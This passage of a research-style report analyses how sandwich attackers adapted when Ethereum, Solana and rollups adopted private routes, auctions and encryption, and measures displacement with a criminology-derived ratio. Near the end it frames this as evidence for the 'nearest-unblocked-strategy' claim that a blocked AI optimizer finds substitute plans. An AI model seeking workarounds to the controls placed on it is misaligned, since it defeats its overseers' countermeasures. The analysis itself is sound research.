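The study then compared the victims with records from four order-flow auctions (OFAs) and found that 62.7% of the 39,461 victims appeared in at least one auction's data. Searchers could therefore have learned something about most of these trades before the trades were executed. But the study doesn't report the same percentage for private trades that nobody attacked, so the figure alone can't show that using an auction raised the risk.

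Among the victims up to February 2025 that matched any auction, 70.4% appeared in both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker data. In *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, Pahari and Canidio (2025) used the same eight-minute sample of candidate blocks from December 2024 as in their study of execution prices. They found 320 private transactions that had gone through MEV Blocker or Flashbots Protect, which uses MEV-Share, and only 14 of them (4.4%) had gone through both. The comparison is rough because the sample is tiny, includes transactions other than swaps and relies on fewer MEV-Share records. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that trades sent to both auctions were much easier to attack, unless the apps that use both also handle unusually vulnerable tokens.

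Each of these auctions normally reveals only part of what an attacker needs. MEV-Share shows only what the sender chooses, according to Flashbots' searcher guide, *Event Stream*. MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction* states that an open service can't stop searchers from misusing its data, so MEV Blocker relies on fake trades to make attacks risky.

If a wallet sends the same trade to both auctions, MEV Blocker shows searchers what the trade would do, but not whether it is real. A searcher who can match it to its entry on MEV-Share, which may hide the details but confirms that a real trade is waiting, can then ignore the fakes. Each auction's protection may have been adequate on its own, but it depended on searchers having no other source of information about the trade.

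Heimbach and colleagues call this a "composition risk". Wallets and apps may use several services to get trades into a block faster or to collect larger rebates, and their users have little control over the choice.

Blink's approved searchers see the full transaction, so they don't need a second source. The study's Blink data starts in August 2025. From then on, 86.2% of the victims that matched any auction appeared in Blink's data, and 46.2% appeared only there.

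These matches show that the trades were exposed, but don't prove where the attacker learned of them. The attacker may have used a source that none of the four datasets covers, and 37.3% of victims matched no auction. Some of these unmatched victims were probably bystanders, since more than half of them shared a sandwich with another victim, compared with about a tenth of the victims found only in Blink's data. One of the study's authors works for Flashbots, which competes with Blink and supplied the study's Blink data.

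### Trades with nothing to backrun

An auction also shows the trade to backrunners, who can make a wide sandwich lose money. In the worked example, the attacker bought ETH with 15,000 USDC and the victim then bought with 30,000. If ETH costs 3,000 USDC elsewhere, a backrunner who trades before the attacker sells will sell ETH into the pool until the pool's price falls back to 3,000. The attacker then receives 14,851 USDC for its ETH and loses 149.

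Heimbach and colleagues checked the 31,259 victims whose trades ran in the same block as the attacker's purchase. For 62.1% of them, they ruled out a profitable backrun among the pools they covered, usually because one of the two tokens had no other active pool. They found a two-pool backrun that would have paid for its own transaction fee in only 1.5% of cases, although longer routes may have existed for some of the rest.

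Many of the victims who used an auction therefore exposed their trades to searchers with almost no chance of a rebate in return. The study recommends that auctions withhold such trades. MEV Blocker already withholds trades that are unlikely to attract a backrun, according to its own guide.

### Private trades in discarded blocks

A private trade also becomes readable if a validator publishes its block too late and the network discards it. Flashbots knew of this danger early on. An undated page of its documentation, *uncle bandit risk*, uses the mining-era word "uncle" for a discarded block and warns that bots can attack its transactions. It recommends that users add a check that makes the transaction fail unless the preceding block is the expected one.

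Heimbach and colleagues examined 9,297 discarded blocks from January 2024 to June 2026. The blocks held 56,730 private swaps, and attackers sandwiched 2,875 of these (5%) when the swaps reached the chain in a later block. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could recover the contents of only about two-thirds of the discarded blocks they identified.

Of these victims, 2,082 had reappeared in the public mempool before being attacked, while attackers had to find the other 793 in the discarded blocks. Attacks on trades that never reappeared began in early 2025, and a single bot attacked 55% of the victims. These attacks are a close substitute for attacks on public trades, since only the source of information differs, but they depend on validators' mistakes and can't grow much unless blocks fail more often.

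Private trades can become public in another way. In their eight-minute sample, Pahari and Canidio found 12 transactions that only one builder had at first and that later appeared in the public mempool. They suspect that a private service sent these transactions to a single builder, then broadcast them when that builder failed to win a block. An attacker sandwiched one of the 12. The count of 30,607 excludes such victims because their trades were public by the time they executed.

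### A much higher count for two months

Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 sandwich attacks on private trades in November and December 2024. The 3,126 victims lost $409,237, about two-thirds of what the seven bots in the later study made in two years, before fees. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer attacks and attribute the difference partly to outages in the archive of public transactions, which made some public trades look private.

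Mancino and Rezzoli also found 123,030 public victims, so their entire private count could be an error if the archive missed just 2.5% of the victims' public broadcasts. They describe their estimates as lower bounds, but missing broadcasts would make the private count too high. Discarded blocks don't explain the private count, since only eight of the private victims were found in such blocks.

The two studies also counted different things. The bot linked to jaredfromsubway.eth, which made most of the frontruns in the earlier count, mainly attacks public trades, so the later study would have excluded it even if some of its victims' trades really were private. The earlier study looked only for attacks within a single block, so it missed those that spanned several.

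Another reason to doubt the earlier study's figure of $293,786 for attackers' profit is that it includes one attack that supposedly earned $37,965, although no victim lost more than $2,745. A sandwich can't take more than its victims lose, so most of the $37,965 must have come from another kind of trade or from a pricing error.

Sandwich attacks on private trades did happen, and the later study gives a better estimate of how many because its labels are stricter. Its count for specialised bots probably understates the total for private trades, because it excludes bots that attack both private and public trades.

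### Seven bots in succession

The bots' code and funding are evidence that one operator ran all seven. Heimbach and colleagues grouped the bots' contracts by similarity and got one group of three and one of four, which merged when they compared the functions each contract offers. The account that created the contracts for six of the bots also funded the account that created the seventh, which matters because similar code could simply have been copied.

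The bots worked in two waves. Within each wave, one bot usually replaced another within a week.

| Active | Attacks | Victims in MEV-Share data | In MEV Blocker data | In Blink data | In no auction's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | 3,031 | 30% | 29% | no data | 67% |
| August–November 2024 | 10,202 | 30% | 38% | no data | 59% |
| August–September 2025 | 983 | 72% | 59% | 59% | 10% |
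| September–October 2025 | 808 | 67% | 34% | 47% | 11% |
| October–November 2025 | 1,563 | 53% | 24% | 64% | 14% |
| November 2025–June 2026 | 13,661 | 30% | 14% | 74% | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 359 | 33% | 16% | 58% | 35% |

The apparent move towards Blink could be due to missing data, since nobody knows how many of the 2024 victims had used it. But the share of victims found in both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker data also fell, from about 27% in the first wave to 10% in the second. Within the second wave, when data existed for all the main auctions, MEV Blocker's share fell from 59% for the first bot to 14% for the largest, while Blink's rose from 59% to 74%.

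Heimbach and colleagues suggest that the operator adapted as the auctions changed. Of all the cases since 2020, this is the closest to a single actor keeping one strategy, here sandwiching, and changing its source of information as defences changed. The new bots reused much of the old code. The second wave also made more money, about $177,000 of the $254,566 in net profit, probably helped by lower network fees.

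It is less clear what the operator was adapting to. The study doesn't identify a countermeasure that ended the first wave in November 2024 or explain the nine months without attacks that followed. Traders' wallets may have switched to Blink for their own reasons, in which case the operator followed its victims. Nor does the study link the operator to earlier attacks on public trades, so the operator may have been a newcomer rather than an existing attacker who moved to private routes.

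OFAs now also run on Base and Arbitrum. Some of them may give searchers signed transactions that only the endpoint and the sequencer would otherwise see. An operator who learned to exploit auctions on Ethereum could try the same on these networks.

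## Up to 2026: commit-reveal schemes and encrypted transactions

A private route protects a trade only if everyone who handles the trade keeps it secret. Commit-reveal schemes and encrypted transactions are meant to remove this reliance on secrecy by hiding the trade even from the builder until its place in the order is fixed.

### Commit first, reveal later

Commit-reveal schemes rely on a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a message but nobody can turn back into the message. A basic scheme has three steps:

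1. The user publishes a hash of the trade, mixed with a random number so that nobody can test likely trades against it.
2. The blockchain records the hash, which fixes the trade's place in the order.
3. The user reveals the trade. The contract checks it against the hash and runs it.

The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names for Ethereum addresses, uses a commit-reveal scheme. Without it, a bot could see someone registering a valuable name, register it first and offer to sell it to them.

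According to *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), a user of a commit-reveal scheme has to send two transactions, which roughly doubles the fee, and wait at least one block. For a swap, the price may move during that wait.

Users can also decide not to reveal, so an attacker can publish hashes of several trades, wait to see what other people reveal, and then reveal only the profitable ones. The scheme could require a deposit that users lose if they don't reveal. But Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach (2025), in *On the limits of encrypted mempools*, point out that hidden trades all look alike, so everyone would have to pay the same deposit, and it would have to be large enough to deter attacks on the biggest trades. Honest users would lose their deposits whenever a network failure stopped them from revealing.

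### When guessing doesn't pay

*Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks* (Canidio and Danos, 2023) works out when commit-reveal stops frontrunning despite this option. In its version, the contract runs trades in the order users reveal them, so an attacker can still jump ahead at the last moment, but only with a message it committed to earlier. Copying the victim's hash doesn't help, because the hash includes the address that must send the reveal.

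The attacker therefore has to guess. Let π be the expected profit from its best guess, given that it can drop a wrong one, let c be the cost of a commitment, and let β be the present value of a dollar received one block later. Canidio and Danos prove that no frontrunning occurs in equilibrium if

π ≤ c / β

Suppose a contract pays $1,000 to the first person to answer a question, and there are 1,000 equally likely answers. A commitment costs $1, and a reveal that is certain to overtake the victim's costs $5. Taking β as 1, a guess has an expected return of $995 / 1,000, or just under $1, before the commitment cost, so attacking loses money. If the attacker has already narrowed the answers to three, the expected return is about $332 and attacking is profitable. The scheme therefore works best against attackers who know nothing about the answer before the victim reveals it.

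A swap is much easier to guess. An attacker who sees a commitment to a particular pool could commit to both a purchase and a sale. If the victim is buying, the attacker buys first and sells afterwards, and if the victim is selling, it does the reverse. Canidio and Danos propose a variant that also hides which contract a commitment is for, so the attacker would have to guess the pool too.

### A committee with a shared key

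Threshold encryption removes the user's option not to reveal:

1. A committee creates a public key for encrypting trades and divides the matching decryption key among its members.
2. The user encrypts a trade with the public key and broadcasts it.
3. A block producer puts the encrypted trades in order without being able to read them.
4. Once the order is final, enough committee members (two-thirds, for example) combine their shares to decrypt the trades, which then run.

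The simplest version publishes a new decryption key for every block. This exposes every trade encrypted for that block, including those that weren't included and are still waiting. Decrypting only the included trades avoids this, but each extra trade adds work for every committee member. Batched schemes let members handle all of a block's trades as one batch, and their messages stay the same size however many trades there are. Fernando, Policharla and colleagues (2025) built such a scheme into a fast consensus protocol in *TrX*. Three of them work for Aptos Labs, and by August 2026 batched encryption had been approved for the Aptos blockchain but not yet switched on.

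According to a glossary by Spark, an earlier threshold system called Shutter has run since mid-2024 on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain compatible with Ethereum's software. Shutter could in principle provide direct evidence of what attackers do when users encrypt their trades. But Heimbach and colleagues searched six other blockchains for sandwich attacks, so there is no comparable count for Gnosis Chain.

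Encryption also doesn't force anyone to include a trade in a block. In *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations*, Akdeniz, Magri and colleagues treat this as the main remaining problem and propose that builders commit in advance to including encrypted trades. All six authors work for Shutter or for Primev, the company that develops mev-commit.

### Ways around the encryption

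Garimidi and colleagues argue that attackers can still learn about encrypted transactions in several ways. Most users would let a wallet encrypt their trades, so the wallet's provider could read them first and sell what it learned. Encryption also leaves metadata visible, such as a transaction's size, its timing, the sender's internet address and the maximum amount of gas. Trades on a particular exchange may use a recognisable amount of gas. An attacker needs only a good enough chance that a hidden transaction is, say, a purchase in a certain pool.

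Users can hide most metadata, but doing so has drawbacks. Padding every transaction to the same size, for example, would waste block space. Fees are the hardest to hide because builders need to know that a transaction can pay before they include it in a block.

Committee members could also decrypt trades early. Garimidi and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the same members attacking the blockchain itself, because secret decryption leaves no public evidence, whereas everyone would see the chain split. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Alhaddad and Kavousi (2026) add in *DecryptChain* that honest users cannot easily recover within the protocol once a committee turns malicious, and they propose a design without a committee.

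Users may give up the protection voluntarily. Few know how much MEV their trade contains, so they may accept a rebate worth less than the information they reveal. Builders could also put readable trades first and encrypted ones at the end of the block, so that users would have to reveal their trades to get a good position.

Garimidi and colleagues expect encryption to encourage speculative MEV, because traders would be less certain of current prices and price gaps would be more common.

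These are arguments rather than measurements, but most of them have a counterpart on networks that hide trades by other means:

| Predicted under encryption | Closest case already observed |
|---|---|
| A wallet or endpoint leaks trades before encrypting them | Endpoints leaked pending trades on Base in August 2023 |
| Timing reveals what a hidden trade probably is | Bots predicted regular traders on Base in 2025 and 2026 |
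| Users reveal trades in return for a rebate | MEV-Share sells the right to backrun private trades |
| Searchers send more speculative trades | Probing bots used half of all gas on Base and Optimism in early 2025 |

The cases on Base make the first two predictions credible, though both cases were short-lived and earned little. The evidence for the last prediction is weaker, because low transaction fees explain much of the probing on rollups. Encryption did not cause displacement in any of the four cases.

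Another objection is that encryption also blocks harmless extraction. *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) finds that all current proposals prevent the auctions that sell backruns within the same block and return money to users. In the earlier worked example, the trader would lose a 225 USDC rebate. Passerat-Palmbach works for Flashbots, which runs one of these auctions, but the objection follows from the design, since searchers can't bid on a trade they can't read. According to Flashbots, the blockchain Osmosis first favoured full encryption but has since begun to allow some forms of MEV extraction.

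### How little an attacker needs to know

If some information will always leak, designers need to know how much leakage they can tolerate. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026) calculates this for a constant-product pool without fees. The attacker in its model knows the pool, the victim's direction and the slippage tolerance, but only a range for the size of the trade. The attacker can place its own trades immediately before and after the victim's, as a builder could even if the victim's trade were encrypted.

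The attacker chooses a frontrun that lets the victim's trade go through whatever its size. A given frontrun worsens the price of a small trade by a larger percentage than that of a big one, so only the smallest possible size matters. If that size is ℓ, the pool holds X of the token the victim is paying with, and the tolerance is τ, the attacker's guaranteed profit before costs is

τ · ℓ · (X + ℓ) / (X + τ · ℓ)

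When the trade is small compared with the pool, this is close to τ · ℓ. For the 30,000 USDC purchase in the earlier example, with a 1% tolerance, the model gives:

| What the attacker knows about the size | Frontrun (USDC) | Guaranteed profit (USDC) | Actual profit (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30,000 | 15,189 | 303 | 303 |
| Between 20,000 and 40,000 | 15,164 | 201 | 302 |
| At most 40,000 | 15,113 | close to 0 | 301 |

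Knowing a trade's exact size helps an attacker decide whether to attack, but hardly improves the attack itself. Suppose each attempt costs 100 USDC. The attacker is then guaranteed a profit only if they know the trade is larger than about 9,970 USDC, which is roughly the cost divided by the tolerance. Halving the tolerance would double that threshold. By this standard, a service could safely reveal that a trade is below 40,000 USDC, but not that it is above 20,000.

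However, attackers don't need a guaranteed profit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks can be profitable on average even if nobody learns anything about the trade's size. In this example, the attacker earns about 1% of the victim's trade, so attacking every purchase in the pool would be profitable if the purchases averaged more than about 10,000 USDC.

Hiding the direction of a trade protects the victim more. If the attacker buys ETH and the victim turns out to be selling it, the attacker's purchase improves the victim's price. Lin and colleagues prove that no single trade chosen in advance can harm both a buyer and a seller. The proof doesn't cover commit-reveal schemes in which the attacker can prepare both trades and choose between them later.

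Even perfect secrecy before the trade leaves the 297 USDC backrun from the earlier example, because the pool's new price is public afterwards.

### Hiding trades from those who would correct a price

Some attacks don't require the attacker to know about anyone else's trades. Marsh (2026) studies one in *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* that involves perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. To keep the contract's price close to the asset's, traders on one side regularly pay those on the other, at a rate that depends on the gap between the two prices. An attacker on the receiving side can collect a larger payment by making a trade that widens the gap while the exchange is measuring it.

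In a public queue, other traders can see a trade that will move the price and place one right behind it that pushes the price back. If trades are encrypted, their order is already final when anyone can read them, so the correction has to wait for the next block, however fast the decryption is.

Marsh illustrates the effect with invented numbers. They would fit an exchange that averages the gap over two minutes, where traders normally halve a distortion about every ten seconds and encryption delays them by one 12-second block. With encryption, the measured gap is 1.8 times as large. The attack is 3.24 times as valuable (1.8 squared), because the attacker earns more from each unit of distortion and finds it worthwhile to create more.

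Encryption also hides other people's trades from the attacker, which could make the attack less accurate. In this example, encryption makes matters worse if the attacker keeps more than 56% of its accuracy. That threshold can drop to 11% if the attacker can also open its futures position inside the hidden batch, before rivals notice the opportunity and bid up the price.

As a remedy, Marsh proposes that the exchange give traders time to correct the price after decryption before it starts measuring. Positions opened in the hidden batch wouldn't qualify for the next payment.

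Liquidations could suffer the same delay. Marsh cites Rondelet and Kilbourn (2023) in *Mempool Privacy* for the point that hiding a trade can delay a liquidation it triggers until a later block, whereas in a public queue both can happen in the same block.

Manipulating futures payments would fit the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim poorly, because the money comes from other holders of futures instead of people swapping tokens, and the attack is possible without encryption. So far it is only a prediction, but if it became more common as a side effect of the countermeasure, it would offset some of the benefit to users.

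### Ethereum's plans in December 2026

Neither of Ethereum's next two upgrades is scheduled to include transaction encryption. Glamsterdam, the first, will build proposer-builder separation into the protocol, but builders will still read and order trades, so sandwich attacks will remain possible. In October, the Ethereum Foundation postponed the upgrade's launch on the Hoodi test network, and it is now due there on December 15. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers haven't set a date for the upgrade on Ethereum itself.

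The next upgrade, Hegotá, may follow in the second quarter of 2027. According to the Ethereum Foundation, by April 2026 developers had chosen FOCIL, a proposal for inclusion lists, as the upgrade's main consensus change. These lists are meant to get valid transactions into a block even if its builder wants to leave them out. They don't hide a trade or fix its position, but they could help with builders who ignore encrypted transactions.

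Encryption itself is at the draft stage, with two proposals, EIP-8105 and LUCID (EIP-8184). LUCID's supporters proposed it as a main feature of Hegotá, but developers chose FOCIL. In *Encrypt The Mempool #5, June 10, 2026* (2026), a working group on encryption describes one specification on its agenda as "Very Draft" and asks for a developer to help with the consensus side. The group is building on both Glamsterdam and FOCIL.

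Its members already expect some attackers to adapt. According to *Encrypt The Mempool #3, April 29, 2026* (2026), they discussed the danger of wide sandwiches, which attackers already use against private trades on Ethereum. Ethereum has no encrypted queue, so nobody can yet observe these attacks against one.

Users might also move. A commenter in *Encrypt The Mempool!*, a discussion of the two drafts, worried that if encryption prevented harmless backruns, people would get worse prices and return to private routes. They would then depend again on the companies that encryption was meant to make unnecessary.

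## How much extraction moved and how much was removed

Attackers found ways to sandwich some of Ethereum's private transactions, but that doesn't show how much of the old extraction they recovered. To measure this, compare how far the blocked form fell with how far its substitute rose. Both can grow simply because people trade more, so each has to be divided by trading volume first:

displacement ratio = (B₁/V₁ − B₀/V₀) ÷ (A₀/V₀ − A₁/V₁)

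Here A is the blocked form of extraction, B is the substitute, V is trading volume, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the block. The ratio has the same interpretation as the displaced share defined earlier, and the two are equal if volume stays the same and B is the only substitute.

### A measure from crime prevention

The ratio is adapted from criminology. When police crack down on one street, burglars may simply move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to measure this. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula as

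WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

where A is crime in the target area, B is crime in the area around it, and C is crime in a similar area that the scheme doesn't affect. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 100 to 110 around it, and stay at 200 in the comparison area. The WDQ is 0.05 ÷ −0.20, or −0.25, so the increase nearby equals a quarter of the reduction.

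A negative WDQ indicates displacement, while a positive one means crime also fell in the surrounding area, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The displacement ratio reverses the sign and uses trading volume instead of the comparison area.

Reviews of crime prevention don't support the idea that displacement is inevitable. Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which removes opportunities for crime, such as by fitting better locks. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the intervention's target. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of policing in small areas. In the 16 with enough data for a combined analysis, crime fell significantly in the targeted areas.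 Crime in the surrounding areas also tended to fall, but the overall change wasn't significant.

These results may not carry over to MEV, since they concern movement between neighbouring places and a bot can change its method without moving anywhere. Cahill also stresses that the measure is descriptive, and Bowers and Johnson warn that its result depends on the choice of comparison area. Trading volume is a weaker control than a comparison area, because it corrects for growth but not for changes in what people trade or in price volatility.

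### The fall in public sandwiches on Ethereum

According to EigenPhi's data, extraction from public sandwich attacks fell from nearly $10 million a month in late 2024 to about $2.5 million by October 2025, a drop of about 75%. Trading grew over the same period, so the drop relative to volume was larger. If trading had grown by half, for example, it would be about 83%.

Press reports differ on how many attacks this involved. Dubey's *Ethereum Price Prediction* gives a total of just over 95,000 for November 2024 to October 2025, whereas CoinDesk gives 60,000 to 90,000 a month for the same period. Dubey's total must be too low, because Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 117,581 public attacks in November and December 2024 alone. It may be the size of a sample.

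Two sets of EigenPhi figures allow a more careful comparison. Mizrach and Yoshida used the firm's data for October 2024, and *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports figures from EigenPhi's dashboard for 30 days around March 2026. The second column below excludes profits from three attacks with mispriced tokens.

| | October 2024 | 30 days around March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 124,946 | about 62,000 |
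| Fees paid by attackers | $7.89 million | $1.40 million |
| Attackers' profit after fees | $0.34 million | about $0.05 million |
| Fees and profit per attack | $66 | $23 |

The number of attacks halved and the amount taken per attack fell by nearly two-thirds, so the total fell by 82%, from $8.2 million to about $1.5 million. The attack count for March 2026 is an estimate, the dashboard's total profit divided by its average profit per attack.

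Fees are a better guide than profits here because they are recorded on the blockchain, while profits depend on how EigenPhi values obscure tokens. EigenPhi's estimates of sandwich profits averaged about $3.5 million a month over the 23 months to October 2024, ten times its estimate for October alone. That average may include pricing errors like those in March 2026.

Heimbach and colleagues also find that the daily number of public sandwiches drops sharply from late 2024, which supports the timing. Their total of 1.79 million attacks is less reliable, because one bot made 985,291 of them and sandwiches made up only 29.3% of its swaps, just above the study's 25% threshold. Raising the threshold to a third would cut the total to 0.76 million, and lowering it to a tenth would raise it to 2.74 million.

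A bot that mixes sandwiches with many other trades can therefore go uncounted. Flashbots noted that detection dropped after jaredfromsubway.eth changed contracts, and this may also account for part of the measured decline.

Mancino and Rezzoli's data, labelled by a different service, ZeroMEV, also show a fall. Their count of public victims, before final checks, fell 41%, from 86,906 in November 2024 to 50,980 in December. Other public swaps fell 18%, so a decline in public trading can explain only part of the drop.

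By March 2026, sandwich attacks cost traders about $3.70 per $100,000 traded on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, according to the corrected estimate in *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*. Only 5% of that volume still went through the public mempool. If those trades bore nearly all of the cost, the traders who made them lost about $74 per $100,000, which is still substantial. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from traders leaving the public mempool.

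Validators lost income as sandwich attacks declined. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that fees on the attackers' closing trades funded 9.6% of builders' payments to validators in October 2024.

### How little came back through private trades

The obvious substitute is sandwiching private trades. The seven bots that specialised in this grossed $622,358 over two years, or about $26,000 a month. That is 0.35% of the $7.5 million monthly fall in EigenPhi's figures. Mancino and Rezzoli's higher estimate is $409,237 in victims' losses over two months, or about $205,000 a month, which is 2.7% of the fall.

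These percentages mix different quantities. EigenPhi's extraction figures don't measure exactly what victims lost, the seven bots' total is profit before transaction fees, and the higher estimate measures victims' losses. Using the bots' profit after fees would lower the first percentage to 0.14%, and using attackers' profits instead of victims' losses would lower the second to 2.0%. Both percentages are below 3% whichever of these measures is used.

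Both figures also overstate the displacement ratio, because they treat all private sandwiches as new. The ratio should count only the increase in private sandwich revenue over the same period as the fall. Under the strict count, that revenue decreased, from $240,985 gross for the one bot active from August to November 2024 to $67,822 for the three that ran between August and November 2025. Mancino and Rezzoli's estimate covers only the last two months of 2024, so it can't show whether private attacks increased afterwards.

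Under the WDQ, a fall in both forms would count as a diffusion of benefits. That would be a generous reading, because nobody knows why the operator stopped for nine months.

Two other close substitutes hardly change the result. Heimbach and colleagues could price fewer than half of the sandwiches on trades from discarded blocks. If the rest earned as much on average, these attacks grossed about $20,000 a month. Suspected sandwiches on swaps arriving over bridges add about $13,000 a month. With the seven bots included, the total is roughly $59,000 a month, or 0.8% of the fall. Using the higher estimate of private attacks raises the share to 3.2%.

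EigenPhi's data may exaggerate the fall. If the true fall were half as large, these shares would double to 1.6% and 6.4%. On this evidence, private routes removed most of the sandwich losses traders would otherwise have suffered, even though some attackers got around the protection.

### A higher ratio on Solana

On Solana, the tight sandwich is the blocked form and the wider sandwich is the substitute. The table compares the period after the Solana Foundation's delistings with the period after JitoSOL's, using the average daily volumes given earlier for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026.

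| Attacks per $1 million traded | June 2024 to January 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 17.6 | 0.1 |
| Wider, including across blocks | 3.3 | 8.0 |

Tight attacks fell by 17.5 and wider ones rose by 4.7, so the increase was about 0.27 of the decrease. That is close to the 0.22 estimated earlier for the three months after Jito closed its mempool, though that estimate wasn't adjusted for volume.

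The result depends heavily on which trades count as volume. Excluding professional market makers' 53% share from the later period, but nothing from the earlier one, raises the ratio to 0.78. This is an upper limit, because some of these firms were already trading in 2024.

Correcting for false matches would instead lower the ratio. If half of the wider attacks counted in each period were accidental patterns, the ratio would fall from 0.27 to 0.13.

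These ratios all compare numbers of attacks rather than money, because Heimbach and colleagues don't give profits for each period. At the study's median of $3.22 per attack before fees, 20,000 attacks a day would earn about $1.9 million a month, more than attackers took from public sandwiches on Ethereum in March 2026. The true total is probably higher, since a few attacks earn far more than the median.

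It is also unclear how much of the decline in tight attacks the delistings caused. Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks 'way down'* reports another explanation, given by Max Resnick of Anza, which develops Solana's validator software. In 2024, users' software sent each transaction to many validators to improve its chance of getting into a block, so dishonest validators saw a lot of trades. With better targeting, fewer validators later saw each transaction. Resnick said that dishonest validators with 10% of the stake could now see only 10% of transactions.

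If he is right, changing the whole system did more than removing particular validators, who might return under new names. Better targeting alone doesn't explain why the remaining attacks moved across blocks, so both changes may have mattered.

### Why cross-domain arbitrage has no ratio

The same formula gives a misleading answer for arbitrage between Ethereum and centralized exchanges. Searchers extracted an average of almost $12 million a month from these trades between August 2023 and March 2025. If two-thirds of that were new, the increase would exceed the entire later fall in public sandwiches, and the ratio would be above 1. But most of the increase came before sandwich bots' income fell, so the bots can't have caused it, and price movements alone can explain much of it.

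Dividing by volume doesn't solve this. If volatility raised arbitrage profit while trading volume stayed the same, the formula would count the whole increase as displacement.

The evidence lacks an estimate of how much arbitrage there would have been if users had kept trading in public. A criminologist would look for a comparison area that the scheme didn't reach, but Ethereum has no obvious equivalent because private routes became available for every pool at once. Researchers might instead find a wallet that changed its default route, then compare pools its users trade in heavily with similar pools they rarely use, before and after the change. If arbitrage rose more in the first group while volatility stayed similar in both, that would be evidence of displacement. For arbitrage between chains, they would also have to separate out the effect of the March 2024 fee cut.

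### The countermeasures compared

The table lists each of the main countermeasures with the closest candidate for a substitute. "Evidence of cause" means evidence that searchers adopted the substitute because of the countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | What searchers lost | Candidate substitute | Evidence of cause | Who bears the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bundles on Ethereum | Nothing, since public bidding stayed open | Sandwiches sent as bundles | Strong, but nobody had blocked the old method | Traders using the public mempool |
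| Batch auctions | Any gain from position within a batch | Gaming of solver rewards | Strong, but the money came from a new source | CoW, and users who got poor quotes |
| Private routes on Ethereum | Sight of pending trades | Sandwiches on trades from discarded blocks | Strong, but limited to a few thousand attacks | Users whose blocks fail, and traders who stay public |
| Private routes on Ethereum | Sight of pending trades | Arbitrage with centralized exchanges | Weak | Liquidity providers |
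| Order-flow auctions | Permission to frontrun the trades on sale | Sandwiches planned with auction data | Moderate, since the attacker's source is inferred | Users whose trades the auctions expose |
| Closing Jito's mempool | A shared view of pending Solana trades | Private mempools | Moderate | Solana traders |
| Delisting Solana validators | Leaks and help with ordering | Sandwiches across blocks | Moderate, since the software also changed | Solana traders, especially users of some trading apps |
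| Hidden queues on rollups | Sight of pending trades | Sandwiches on predictable traders | Moderate, and the sums are tiny | Automated traders with regular habits |
| Hidden queues on rollups | Sight of pending trades | Speculative arbitrage | Weak for sandwich bots, since low fees explain most of its growth | People who run nodes or pay higher fees |
| Arrival-order rule on Tron | The option of buying an earlier position | Races to reach the block producer first | Moderate, but not proven | Tron traders |
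| Encrypted transactions | Sight of trades, even for builders | None measured | None yet | Unknown |

Apart from bundles, the clearest cases of substitution on Ethereum and the rollups involve small sums, partly because researchers can trace a few bots individually and see what information they used. Arbitrage with centralized exchanges involves far more money, but it is harder to trace and many other things affect the total. A large displacement could therefore be harder to detect than a small one, so the low ratio for Ethereum applies only to substitutes that still take money from users by trading ahead of them.

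## How a market of searchers differs from a single optimizer

The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim concerns one agent that keeps its goal and changes its plan. The MEV record comes from thousands of bots whose owners compete, copy one another and often quit. Some of these differences make the record weaker evidence about AI, while others suggest an AI would find substitutes more readily than searchers do.

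### Substitutes from newcomers

When designers block one form of extraction, the substitute may come from people who never used the old form. Heimbach and colleagues counted 386 sandwich bots on Solana while Jito's mempool was open, 287 after it closed, 2,082 after the Solana Foundation's delistings, 4,256 after Marinade's and 3,115 after JitoSOL's. These counts add up to 10,126, but the study found only 8,631 different bots, so about 83% or more of them attacked in just one of the five periods.

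New bots don't always have new owners, though, since anyone can open another Solana wallet. On Ethereum, a bot is usually a contract whose code is fixed once published, so an owner who wants different code has to publish a new contract. In *Light into Darkness*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2,052 Ethereum bots and found that 75% of them only carry out instructions from a program outside the blockchain, which lets their owners change strategy without changing address. Counts of addresses can therefore exaggerate turnover among searchers and also miss changes in what they do.

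Most of these bots were specialists. Of the 605 that ran sandwich attacks, only 74 also did arbitrage. Some professional developers offer ready-made bot code for a share of the profit, so a strategy can spread to people who couldn't have invented it.

If a newcomer finds the substitute, that shows the opportunity existed, but not that the blocked searcher looked for it. This weakens the comparison with a single agent. However, the claim also covers any search process that favours the substitute for the same reasons it favoured the blocked strategy, and competition for profit can be such a process even if no individual searcher adapts.

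### How selection can imitate an optimizer

*To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) models this for two kinds of arbitrage bot on Base. Targeted bots work out a trade in advance and send a compact transaction. Scanning bots probe many pools in each transaction, which uses more of the block's capacity. When Base began splitting its blocks in July 2025, heavy transactions became less likely to fit into the earliest part.

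Let η be the chance that a scanning bot can still compete for the earliest place. For each kind of bot, let κ be the value of the opportunities it can reach divided by its running costs. If new bots enter until nobody makes a profit, the relative numbers of each kind are

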